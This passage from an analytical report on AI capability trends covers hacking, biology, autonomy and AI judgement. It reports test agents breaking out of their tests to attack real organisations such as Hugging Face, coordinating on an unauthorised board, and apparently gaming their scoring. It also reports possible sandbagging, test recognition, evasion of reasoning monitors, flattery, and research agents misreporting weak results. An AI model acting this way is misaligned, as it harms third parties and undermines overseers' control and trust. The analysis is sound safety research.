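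Attackers have adopted AI, but they mostly seem to use it for tasks that require much less than the abilities AISI has measured. Developers restrict access to their most capable models, which probably explains part of this gap. The gap may not last long. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to have hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because such models have trailed the leading ones by four to six months.

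### Biology: good on paper, unclear at the bench

In biology, AI's performance depends a great deal on whether the test involves writing or laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best laboratory experiment so far. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of recreating a virus. About half of them, chosen at random, had AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet.

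Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, slightly short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

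This result doesn't rule out that AI helps. So few people completed the core tasks that even if AI had doubled their chances, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect about seven times out of ten. The models tested are also more than a year old, and no one seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

Results from tests of written work are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* summarises the first edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI checked in a laboratory whether the plans were feasible. A good plan is useful, but the randomised trial suggests that many beginners with good advice still fail in the laboratory.

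OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical risks. Roughly, that means the model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wanted to create a known threat. The rating doesn't mean that novices have succeeded with the model's help. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but that the model hadn't reached the threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon.

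The latest outside test found less change in biology than in hacking. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, but reports mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change". OpenAI's own results were similar. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level and rose slightly on those for the Critical level, and worries that the model may have done worse on purpose. That is hard to rule out, but slow progress would also be expected in a field where experiments take days or weeks.

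### Why METR lost track of task horizons

An AI system that resisted human control would have to pursue a goal for a long time. METR's task horizon is the closest thing to a measure of this, although it covers ordinary software work that people have asked for. The 50 per cent horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR later cut some of the recent values by up to 20 per cent. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80 per cent horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure for hacking.

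METR then began to run out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks that it often fails. If it completes nearly everything, they can't tell from the data whether the fitted curve should cross 50 per cent at 20 hours or at 200. In May 2026 METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

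Longer tasks are expensive to create. Someone has to design a problem that would take an expert a week, and preferably pay several experts to spend that week on it. Models may improve considerably in the meantime. We therefore can't infer from the end of reliable measurements whether progress has slowed.

### Can a model copy itself?

A system that could copy itself onto other computers would be harder to switch off. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that tests the separate abilities needed for self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. The best of the five models tested could usually complete the tasks in 15 of the groups given ten attempts, but the models struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication.

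Later models did better, and Transformer reports that AISI found fast increases in these abilities. However, passing each part separately is much easier than doing all of it undetected. If eight parts were necessary and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, a single attempt would succeed only 17 per cent of the time. But some failures can be repaired, and a model that can try again may not need to get everything right first time.

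### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026 agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 joined the attack. (They had no trouble with coordination, although they were all working for the same company.)

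The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a later incident in which agents given internet access for a hacking test took "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and was able to resume most of its work around the end of September. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

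These incidents are stronger evidence than a simulation in one respect, because the agents actually crossed boundaries their operators had set. They also show that oversight can fail for several days at a company that specialises in building these systems. But all the agents were taking part in hacking tests, so they already had instructions to attack something. They attacked the wrong targets, which is different from an agent starting to hack while doing office work.

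### How close is this to a takeover?

None of it amounts to loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term, where nobody has a clear way to regain control. OpenAI contained its agents and paused some of its training for two weeks. To take over anything important, an AI system would have to keep operating after people tried to stop it, and probably hold on to money and computing power for months. None of these agents is known to have done that. The known motive at Hugging Face was closer to cheating in an exam than to seizing power.

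That is only partly reassuring. A system with a harmless aim can do a lot of damage if it treats security as an obstacle, and an agent trying to get a better score has some reason to avoid being stopped before it gets one. The ability of hundreds of agents to work together undetected would also be useful for doing things much more harmful than cheating.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested whether its models would do something similar again. It gave them very difficult or impossible hacking tasks alongside decoys, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

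This result is less convincing because models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, says the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Thezvi thinks GPT-6 Astra was already very good at recognising tests, sometimes without saying so. If he is right, avoiding every decoy doesn't show that a model is well behaved, because it may have spotted them.

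OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. It is the first publicly released model to reach that level. This matters for how quickly the other abilities will develop, but it isn't evidence that the model is pursuing its own aims.

### The two records, year by year

The table gives the most advanced stage (shown, reliable or adopted) for which there is reasonable evidence by the end of each year. Most entries for 2022 and 2023 are less certain because few people were running good tests.

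| Ability | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Not yet | Not yet | Shown | Shown | Reliable on ordinary questions a few months ahead |
| Bargaining | Shown, in a game | Shown | Shown | Shown | Reliable on price; adopted by some firms |
| Mediation | Not yet | Not yet | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Treaty verification | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Parts shown |
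| Cyber | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Shown; first known adoption | Reliable in simulations; adopted by attackers for simpler work |
| Biology | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Shown, for written plans | Shown, for written plans |
| Autonomy | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Parts shown | Shown, in unauthorised attacks |

Forecasting has also been partly adopted, since hedge funds already buy AI forecasts, but rival governments don't yet rely on a shared system. "Adopted" hardly applies to autonomy, because AI systems can act against human control without anyone choosing to use them for that.

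The cyber row changed fastest. AISI says that in 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, and none could do an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. Bargaining had a three-year head start but has moved less, at least by these labels.

### Did forecasting and hacking reach expert level together?

They reached comparable marks within months of each other in 2026, but the order depends on which marks one compares.

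| Comparison | Forecasting | Cyber | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie with professional forecasters, against completing a 20-hour attack | Spring 2026 | April 2026 | Too close to say |
| Likely parity with superforecasters, against completing a 20-hour attack | July 2026 | April 2026 | Cyber, by three months |
| Likely parity with superforecasters, against a Critical rating | July 2026 | September 2026 | Forecasting, by two months |
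| Shared use by rival governments, against use by attackers | Not yet | Autumn 2025 | Cyber |

The first three rows measure different things. Parity compares the system with people on average accuracy over many questions, including the ones it gets badly wrong. A simulated attack has a fixed goal, and a model can count as having "solved" the range after failing seven times out of ten. A threshold rating is a company's judgement about what a model could do in the world, which depends on the evidence the company has gathered and how cautious it wants to be.

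The comparison depends heavily on the standard used for each ability. AI would have reached the expert mark in forecasting well before 2026 if it had needed only three excellent forecasts out of ten. If AI hackers had to match a team of leading professionals on average, on the same networks and against active defenders, nobody could say whether they had met that standard, because AISI's ranges don't test this.

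The dates also depend on when somebody built the test. AISI announced the Zero Energy result in December, but GPT-6 Astra, which also solved Zero Energy, had been available to some customers since September, so AISI measured the ability about three months after it reached customers. Forecasting may have a similar delay, because forecasts can't be scored until the events happen.

Biology's place in the order depends even more on the measure used. It is well behind forecasting on laboratory results, because there is no clear evidence that AI helps more novices complete the whole process. By OpenAI's ratings, though, biology came early. The company said in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level, a year before AI reached likely parity with superforecasters.

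Neither coordination nor dangerous abilities came first across the board, but AI is further ahead in hacking than in treaty verification on all three measures: first demonstrations, reliability and use. That would still be true if AISI's results turned out to be half as good as they look. Hacking also leads mediation on reliability and use, though mediation may have been demonstrated slightly earlier.

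Nobody can yet test whether AI has reached expert level at checking compliance with an AI treaty, because no government has trained a team of inspectors to compare it with. AI can already be compared with superforecasters at forecasting and with professional security testers at hacking.

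## Do judgement and wisdom lag behind technical skill?

AI systems still seem worse at judgement than at technical work, though the gap varies. By late 2026 they could prove new theorems and forecast about as well as the best people, but they had run research projects badly and tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The size of the gap is uncertain because judgement is hardest to measure in the areas where AI seems weakest.

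Norvia and Palen would need both technical skill and judgement. An adviser with strong technical skill but poor judgement could draft an excellent inspection clause for a treaty that Norvia should never sign.

### What would count as wisdom?

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve. Such problems may involve values that nobody can put on one scale, outcomes that nobody can list in advance, or conditions that change too fast for past data to help much. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague because she realises the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

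The cardiologist's two sensible rules, to trust her own judgement and to trust people who know more, conflict here. Choosing between them takes metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking. Johnson and colleagues say people use it to find missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result isn't absurd. They argue that AI is particularly weak at metacognition, though they last edited the paper in May 2025 and models have improved a good deal since.

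Wisdom in this sense covers several abilities, and someone could test each of them.

| Ability | What a wise adviser does | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | Tells the café owner that nobody can say yet whether the strike will happen | Compare stated confidence with results, and include questions that have no findable answer |
| Weighing conflicting interests | Notices that one neighbour wants privacy and the other wants light | Describe the same dispute from each side and see whether the advice agrees |
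| Choosing which problem to work on | Drops a line of research that is going nowhere | Offer more projects than there is time for, and compare what comes of them |
| Reasoning without an answer key | Helps a minister decide how far to trust a rival's promise | Have experts grade the reasoning without knowing who wrote it |

A computer could score the first two tests, at least roughly. The others depend on somebody's opinion of the work.

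### Why wisdom might come late

Judgement and wisdom lack almost everything that makes software easy to practise. Models have few good examples of wise advice to learn from, and experts disagree about which ones are good. Reviewers disagree even in AI research, where they share a training and a vocabulary. NeurIPS, a leading conference, found in 2014 and 2021 that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Feedback on real decisions is also slow, so developers rely partly on people's ratings. Johnson and colleagues point out that an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

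In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding which research directions are worth pursuing. Adding more judges helps less on these tasks because everyone misses the same error, whereas random mistakes would tend to cancel out.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency, has long argued that these obstacles will badly hinder AI in philosophy. His post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI philosophy to the deformed hands in early AI pictures. Good training images of hands were scarce, as good philosophy is. But developers could photograph more hands, they understood how hands work, and anyone could see a sixth finger. Dai sees no equivalent remedies for philosophy. AI-drawn hands did get much better, as he later acknowledged,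 but he had expected that, so the improvement isn't evidence against his argument.

He worries that technology may keep advancing faster than people's ability to use it wisely, until some people can permanently lock in whatever values they hold at the time. Suppose AI makes technical work ten times as fast and philosophy three times as fast. A society that used to make ten years of philosophical progress with each decade's worth of new technology would then make only three years' worth.

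The gap could also shrink. In the discussion under Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that people are only barely capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them in philosophy than in technology. He called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. Dai replied that developers might spend more on technical skill because customers want it more. That reply looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 2019, given how much of the spending has gone into coding.

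### Work that people can only argue about

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people check it. Some research only has to raise a number, such as a model's test score. In ordinary science, people check answers mostly through experiments and proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can only think about an answer and argue over it.

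His definition depends on whether the work can be checked, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because experiments and mathematics could test it. Much of the advice Norvia's government needs would count. For example, the government can't test advice on whether to trust Palen before it has to decide.

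Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of judging such work, since their disagreements last so long. But he doesn't conclude that AI will necessarily be slower to learn it. Philosophers often agree that an argument is good even when they reject its conclusion, so a trainer could score the quality of arguments. The work also doesn't require waiting for experiments. He already finds AI models better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates.

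In his later essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, expects sufficiently advanced AI to become good at philosophy eventually without special effort. He worries more that it won't be disposed to use that ability the way people would want. One of his examples is manipulation. An AI mediator might be unsure whether presenting an offer a certain way would manipulate Palen's minister. It can't always just ask him, because the wording of the question might determine his answer.

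If Carlsmith is right about "eventually", Dai's problem is about timing, which is what matters here. An AI adviser that becomes wise three years after AI hackers become reliable would miss much of the period when it was most needed.

### Good proofs and bad papers

The clearest contrast in 2026 is between mathematics and open-ended research on AI. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI's earlier claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was also based on this model's work. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

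Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work that depends more on that sort of judgement. The researchers gave each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of one of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

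The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled the researchers' own. But the researchers gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had dismissed ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their model credit unspent.

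The agents also had AI reviewers assess their drafts over dozens of rounds. These reviewers never once recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In terms of metacognition, the monitoring worked fairly well but the steering didn't. This is a narrower weakness than having no judgement at all, and perhaps an easier one to fix, since a scaffold could force an agent to start again after enough bad reviews. (The agents also ignored explicit rules about their schedule and the length of their papers, so they might have needed some forcing.)

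Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. They were also comparing six days of work with months of work. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared, so the original software probably didn't cause them. The mathematical results came from a different and later model, which weakens the contrast with mathematics, and OpenAI's collection doesn't show how often that model failed. The case studies are good evidence that technical skill was ahead of research judgement in mid-2026, but we can infer little from them about how long that will last.

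### Advice that people like

Training that rewards pleasing the user can make a model flatter people, which AI researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training signals that kept flattery in check.

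*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

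Flattery would be a bad quality in an adviser to a negotiator. If Norvia's and Palen's ministers each prepared with a flattering assistant, both might arrive more certain of their case and less willing to give way, yet they would still recommend the assistant to colleagues.

It also weakens one reply to Dai. A commenter on his post about hands argued that people would easily notice if AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't hand it important decisions, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But the people in the flattery experiments preferred the worse advice. Dai answered that AI trained to persuade might win people over with bad philosophical arguments that they don't know how to resist.

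The same caution applies to people's ratings of moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. The study measured how the advice came across to readers, so it doesn't show that the advice was good, though it may well have been.

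Calibration, the match between a system's confidence and its accuracy, is easier to score. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs c points, a model whose chance of being right is p should answer only when

p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of three points therefore makes it worth answering only above 75 per cent confidence.

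OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and hardly ever declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −51 out of 100 and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Models can evidently become better at recognising what they don't know, provided they are no longer rewarded for guessing.

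There is much less evidence about strategic advice. Some of the closest comes from simulations such as the trade game described earlier, in which a model often reached agreements that did its country little good.

### When judgement turned out to be learnable

Forecasting is the strongest evidence against a general lag, because many people thought it needed human judgement. One of them, the forecaster who writes Telling the Future, wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, it had probably matched superforecasters. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge, but changed his mind partly because they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He still finds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, and that they sometimes misapply probability or miss connections, but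 he notes that people make the same mistakes.

However, forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, and developers used those outcomes for training. AI's progress in forecasting shows that it can learn a kind of judgement once someone finds a way to score it, but not that judgement improves automatically with technical skill.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post on Forethought's site, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI might be able to. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, and some philosophical knowledge followed, even though evolution never selected them for getting philosophical questions right. Training AI on problems with known answers might likewise produce a general ability to reason that extends to philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models above most undergraduates at philosophy but below doctoral students, and gives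 about a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

The main weakness in this argument, according to the post, is that reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent. A system that starts from bad moral intuitions could then become perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Many people also reason very well about engineering without being especially wise about anything else.

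Some people who test models for wisdom have been pleasantly surprised. Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes how the researcher known as davidad found in 2025 that one leading model after another had started to answer his questions well. This is one person's impression, and people disagree about whether a good answer shows wisdom.

### Wisdom or a good impression of it?

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of wise-sounding text and can easily write more. If the café owner's assistant gives her good advice every time, she has no reason to care whether it is imitating somebody. The difference between imitation and good judgement matters in unfamiliar situations, such as two governments negotiating over AI, where copying what wise people said before may not work.

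Asking an AI system to explain its answer isn't enough to show whether the answer is wise, because AI systems can give false explanations. They are also good at imitating wise explanations. A useful test therefore needs cases where a wise answer differs from one that merely sounds wise.

Johnson and colleagues suggest starting with the dilemmas that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Models have probably seen the originals in training, so researchers would have to write new versions that keep the structure and change the details. Human raters, or AI raters that agree with them, would then score the reasoning as well as the conclusion, although persuasive writing can still mislead raters.

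Testing for consistency avoids that problem. Researchers could describe 100 disputes between neighbours to a model twice, giving the same facts but writing as a different neighbour each time. If the model tells both neighbours they are in the right in 40 of the disputes, it has contradicted itself 40 times, and researchers can count those contradictions without knowing who was right. The test can reveal flattery, but a model could pass by being consistently wrong, so passing wouldn't show that it is wise.

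Bentham's Bulldog describes another idea, from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would find out which system did best on questions with known answers, then trust it on questions without them. This works only if the same way of reasoning suits both kinds of question. To gather evidence about that, Carlsmith suggests training a system on easier tasks, measuring how well its skill carries over to harder ones that people can still check, and using the result to estimate how well it will carry over to tasks they can't check.

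A more decisive test could combine several of these ideas with the method that Kirgis and colleagues used:

1. Researchers collect several dozen real decisions that haven't become public, such as which project a laboratory should fund or whether a company should settle a dispute.
2. AI systems and experienced human advisers get the same papers and the same amount of time.
3. The researchers remove a crucial fact from some of the files and record which advisers notice.
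4. Experts grade all the advice without knowing who wrote it or how things turned out.
5. Years later, the researchers compare the grades with the results.

If the AI systems matched the people on the experts' grades but missed more of the removed facts and did worse in the final comparison, they would look like fluent imitators. If they matched the people on everything, it would be hard to argue that they lacked judgement. By the time the last step was finished, newer models would have replaced the ones tested, so governments deciding how far to trust AI advice would have to rely mostly on the first four steps.

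## Can coordinating abilities be advanced without the dangerous ones?

Coordinating abilities can be advanced a little without the dangerous ones, and perhaps more in some fields than in others. AI models that do well on one test mostly do well on the rest, so a model that is better at forecasting tends to be better at hacking too. Special effort can still bring one ability forward, by roughly six to twelve months in the best-measured case. That is enough to change which of two abilities arrives first when they are close, but not when one is years behind.

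### One number for many skills

To measure how closely abilities move together, researchers look for a general capability factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the difference between models across many tests. The usual method is principal component analysis. Suppose four imaginary models take three tests:

| Model | Coding | Hacking | Forecasting | General score (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
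| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | −1.8 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 | −1.3 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 | 1.3 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 | 1.8 |

The first two steps below produce the last column, and the third gives the share of the differences it accounts for:

1. Convert each test score to the number of standard deviations above or below that test's average.
2. Search for the weighted sum of the three converted scores that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or bigger weights would always win.)
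3. Divide the variance of that sum by the total variance of all the tests.

For these models the answer is

G = 0.61 × coding + 0.56 × hacking + 0.56 × forecasting

The three converted tests each have a variance of 1, so their total variance is 3. G has a variance of 2.47, so this single number accounts for 82 per cent of the differences between the models. The remaining 18 per cent includes C being better at hacking than D, even though D is better overall.

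Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 real models and eight tests in areas such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three for about 97 per cent. Within each family of models, the general score rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability.

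*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a similar factor using 12 tests. The factor accounted for 78 per cent of the variation among models with only their initial training and 71 per cent among chat models. The paper then checked whether popular AI safety tests measured anything else. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades conversations by how much people would probably like them, had a correlation of 79 per cent with general capability. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82 per cent with each other.

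Ren and colleagues worry that companies will present ordinary improvements as progress on safety. A company could do the same with coordination, announcing a breakthrough in AI mediation when it had only built a larger model. Reporting how strongly a mediation test correlates with general capability would expose this. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40 per cent as low, and they found it hard to guess in advance which tests would fall below that.

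The large percentages are less mysterious than they look. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for a share of

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

Across the chat models Ren and colleagues studied, the average correlation between tests was 0.675. With 12 tests, the formula gives a general factor that accounts for 70 per cent of the variance, almost exactly the share they found. The general factor therefore mostly restates the correlations and doesn't explain what causes them.

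### What the general factor leaves out

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, repeated the analysis on newer and more varied tests. The first component captured only about half the variation. A second, much smaller component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models fit this pattern, while OpenAI's models were at the other end.

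Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that Claude's advantage in software had lasted, while its disadvantage in mathematics might be shrinking. In mathematics, two recent versions were within one point of their general score. The author suspects that Anthropic gave Claude this profile on purpose, by concentrating on coding agents. If so, a developer's priorities can shift a model's strengths, though perhaps not for long.

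The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (August 2026) scores each model on four skills instead of one. The lab named the skills after abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Four skills predicted left-out scores much better than one. The analysis also includes people, who do better than models on some abstract puzzles but worse on difficult science questions. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that a new release is usually better than the last one.

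The four-skill version gives little reason to think that good abilities can be separated from bad ones. Questions about knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons fell on the same axis as questions about ordinary advanced science. None of the four axes is about dealing with people, so the analysis can't show whether mediation would separate from the other abilities.

### What follows for the order

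If general capability dominates, coordinating and dangerous abilities rise together. Which one arrives first then depends on how much general capability each needs, and on any extra boost it gets. Very roughly, an ability arrives after

(T − e) / g

months, where T is the increase in general capability it still needs, e is the boost from special effort, measured in the same points, and g is the monthly growth in general capability.

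Suppose AI capability grows by one point a month, and hacking needs 10 more points while mediation needs 16. Hacking would arrive six months before mediation. An effort that gave mediation an 8-point boost would make it arrive two months before hacking. If treaty verification needs 40 more points, the same boost would still leave it almost two years behind hacking.

This assumes that the pattern among existing models will continue, which it may not. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so developers can only improve all skills together. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Test scores would look about the same in both worlds. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person and could do nothing else,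 came from something like the contingent world. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence that we are still in a contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training as somewhat better evidence.

In a contingent world, a developer could build an AI that was excellent at mediation and useless at hacking. But progress in other areas of AI would do little to improve it, so somebody would have to fund every improvement.

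Differences in the models' release dates also inflate the correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, but warns that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. The correlation could be much lower among models released within a few months of each other.

Some skills lack good tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the recent speed-up in AI progress may not extend to tasks that are hard to check, which would include much of diplomacy. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but these can't show which field is improving faster because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

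Some writers deny that AI has anything like a general intelligence. Computers mastered chess long before conversation, and language models could write decent essays while still miscounting the letters in a word. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more narrowly that AI capability has no true scale, so a steady rise on an index may not be a steady rise in what AI can do. These are good reasons not to treat the factor as something inside the machine. The correlations are still real, but they don't show which new ability will appear next, which is what Norvia and Palen would most like to know.

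### How many months does special effort buy?

Forecasting offers the best estimate. People in the field often put specialised systems about six months ahead of general models. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives nine months, based on a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. The five best bots with a scaffold beat the same underlying model without one by 5 to 11 points per question, while leading general models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing one by the other gives

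5 / 0.9 ≈ 6 months, and 11 / 0.9 ≈ 12 months

So six months is at the low end of the range this tournament suggests. But the five best entrants in any tournament owe their rank partly to luck, which would make the range too high. The data are also old. In July 2026, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted that the nine-month estimate was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low.

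More recent results don't settle the question. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that systems from two large companies and a start-up were level with superforecasters. The rules let all of them use scaffolds and extra training, so the ranking compares specialised systems with each other. Start-ups' lead over large companies looks smaller than the lead scaffolds give over plain models.

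A scaffold costs little. In a survey of bot makers after the autumn tournament, prize winners typically called a model about 28 times per question, splitting the work into research, forecasting and criticism, while the others called it about seven times. The top 15 spent about $1.40 a question. The hours people spent building their bots were almost unrelated to their scores.

The choice of general model still mattered more. In the first four tournaments, the largest difference between bots was whether they used a leading model, and some very simple bots finished in the top five. Scaffolds made a visible difference only after nearly everyone had switched to a leading model. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* likewise attributes much of the improvement in AI forecasting to large companies' spending on bigger models.

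No equally good comparison exists for hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses about fifteen cybersecurity tests to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Both are general models, so these leads don't measure the benefit of a specialised system, but they do mean that a single release can advance a dangerous ability by about as much as a good scaffold advances forecasting.

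The maintainers of curl, a very widely used piece of software, had reportedly run several AI scanners over their code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that older models in specialised security tools had already found nearly everything the new model could. But curl is only one program, and an unusually well-inspected one. The example also concerns finding flaws, whereas Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks.

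Specialized training can produce a large lead in bargaining, but only in a narrow setting. The mid-sized model that Liu and colleagues trained far outdid GPT-5.1 in the game it had practised, but missed many more sales than GPT-5.1 when the game changed. Nobody seems to have plotted general models' bargaining skill over time, so we can't tell how many months of general progress this lead equals.

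### Pushing the useful abilities

Differential technological development means reducing the risks of new technologies by influencing the order in which people develop them. One version, def/acc, focuses on speeding up defensive technologies. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* applies the idea to particular uses of AI and suggests four ways to bring them about sooner.

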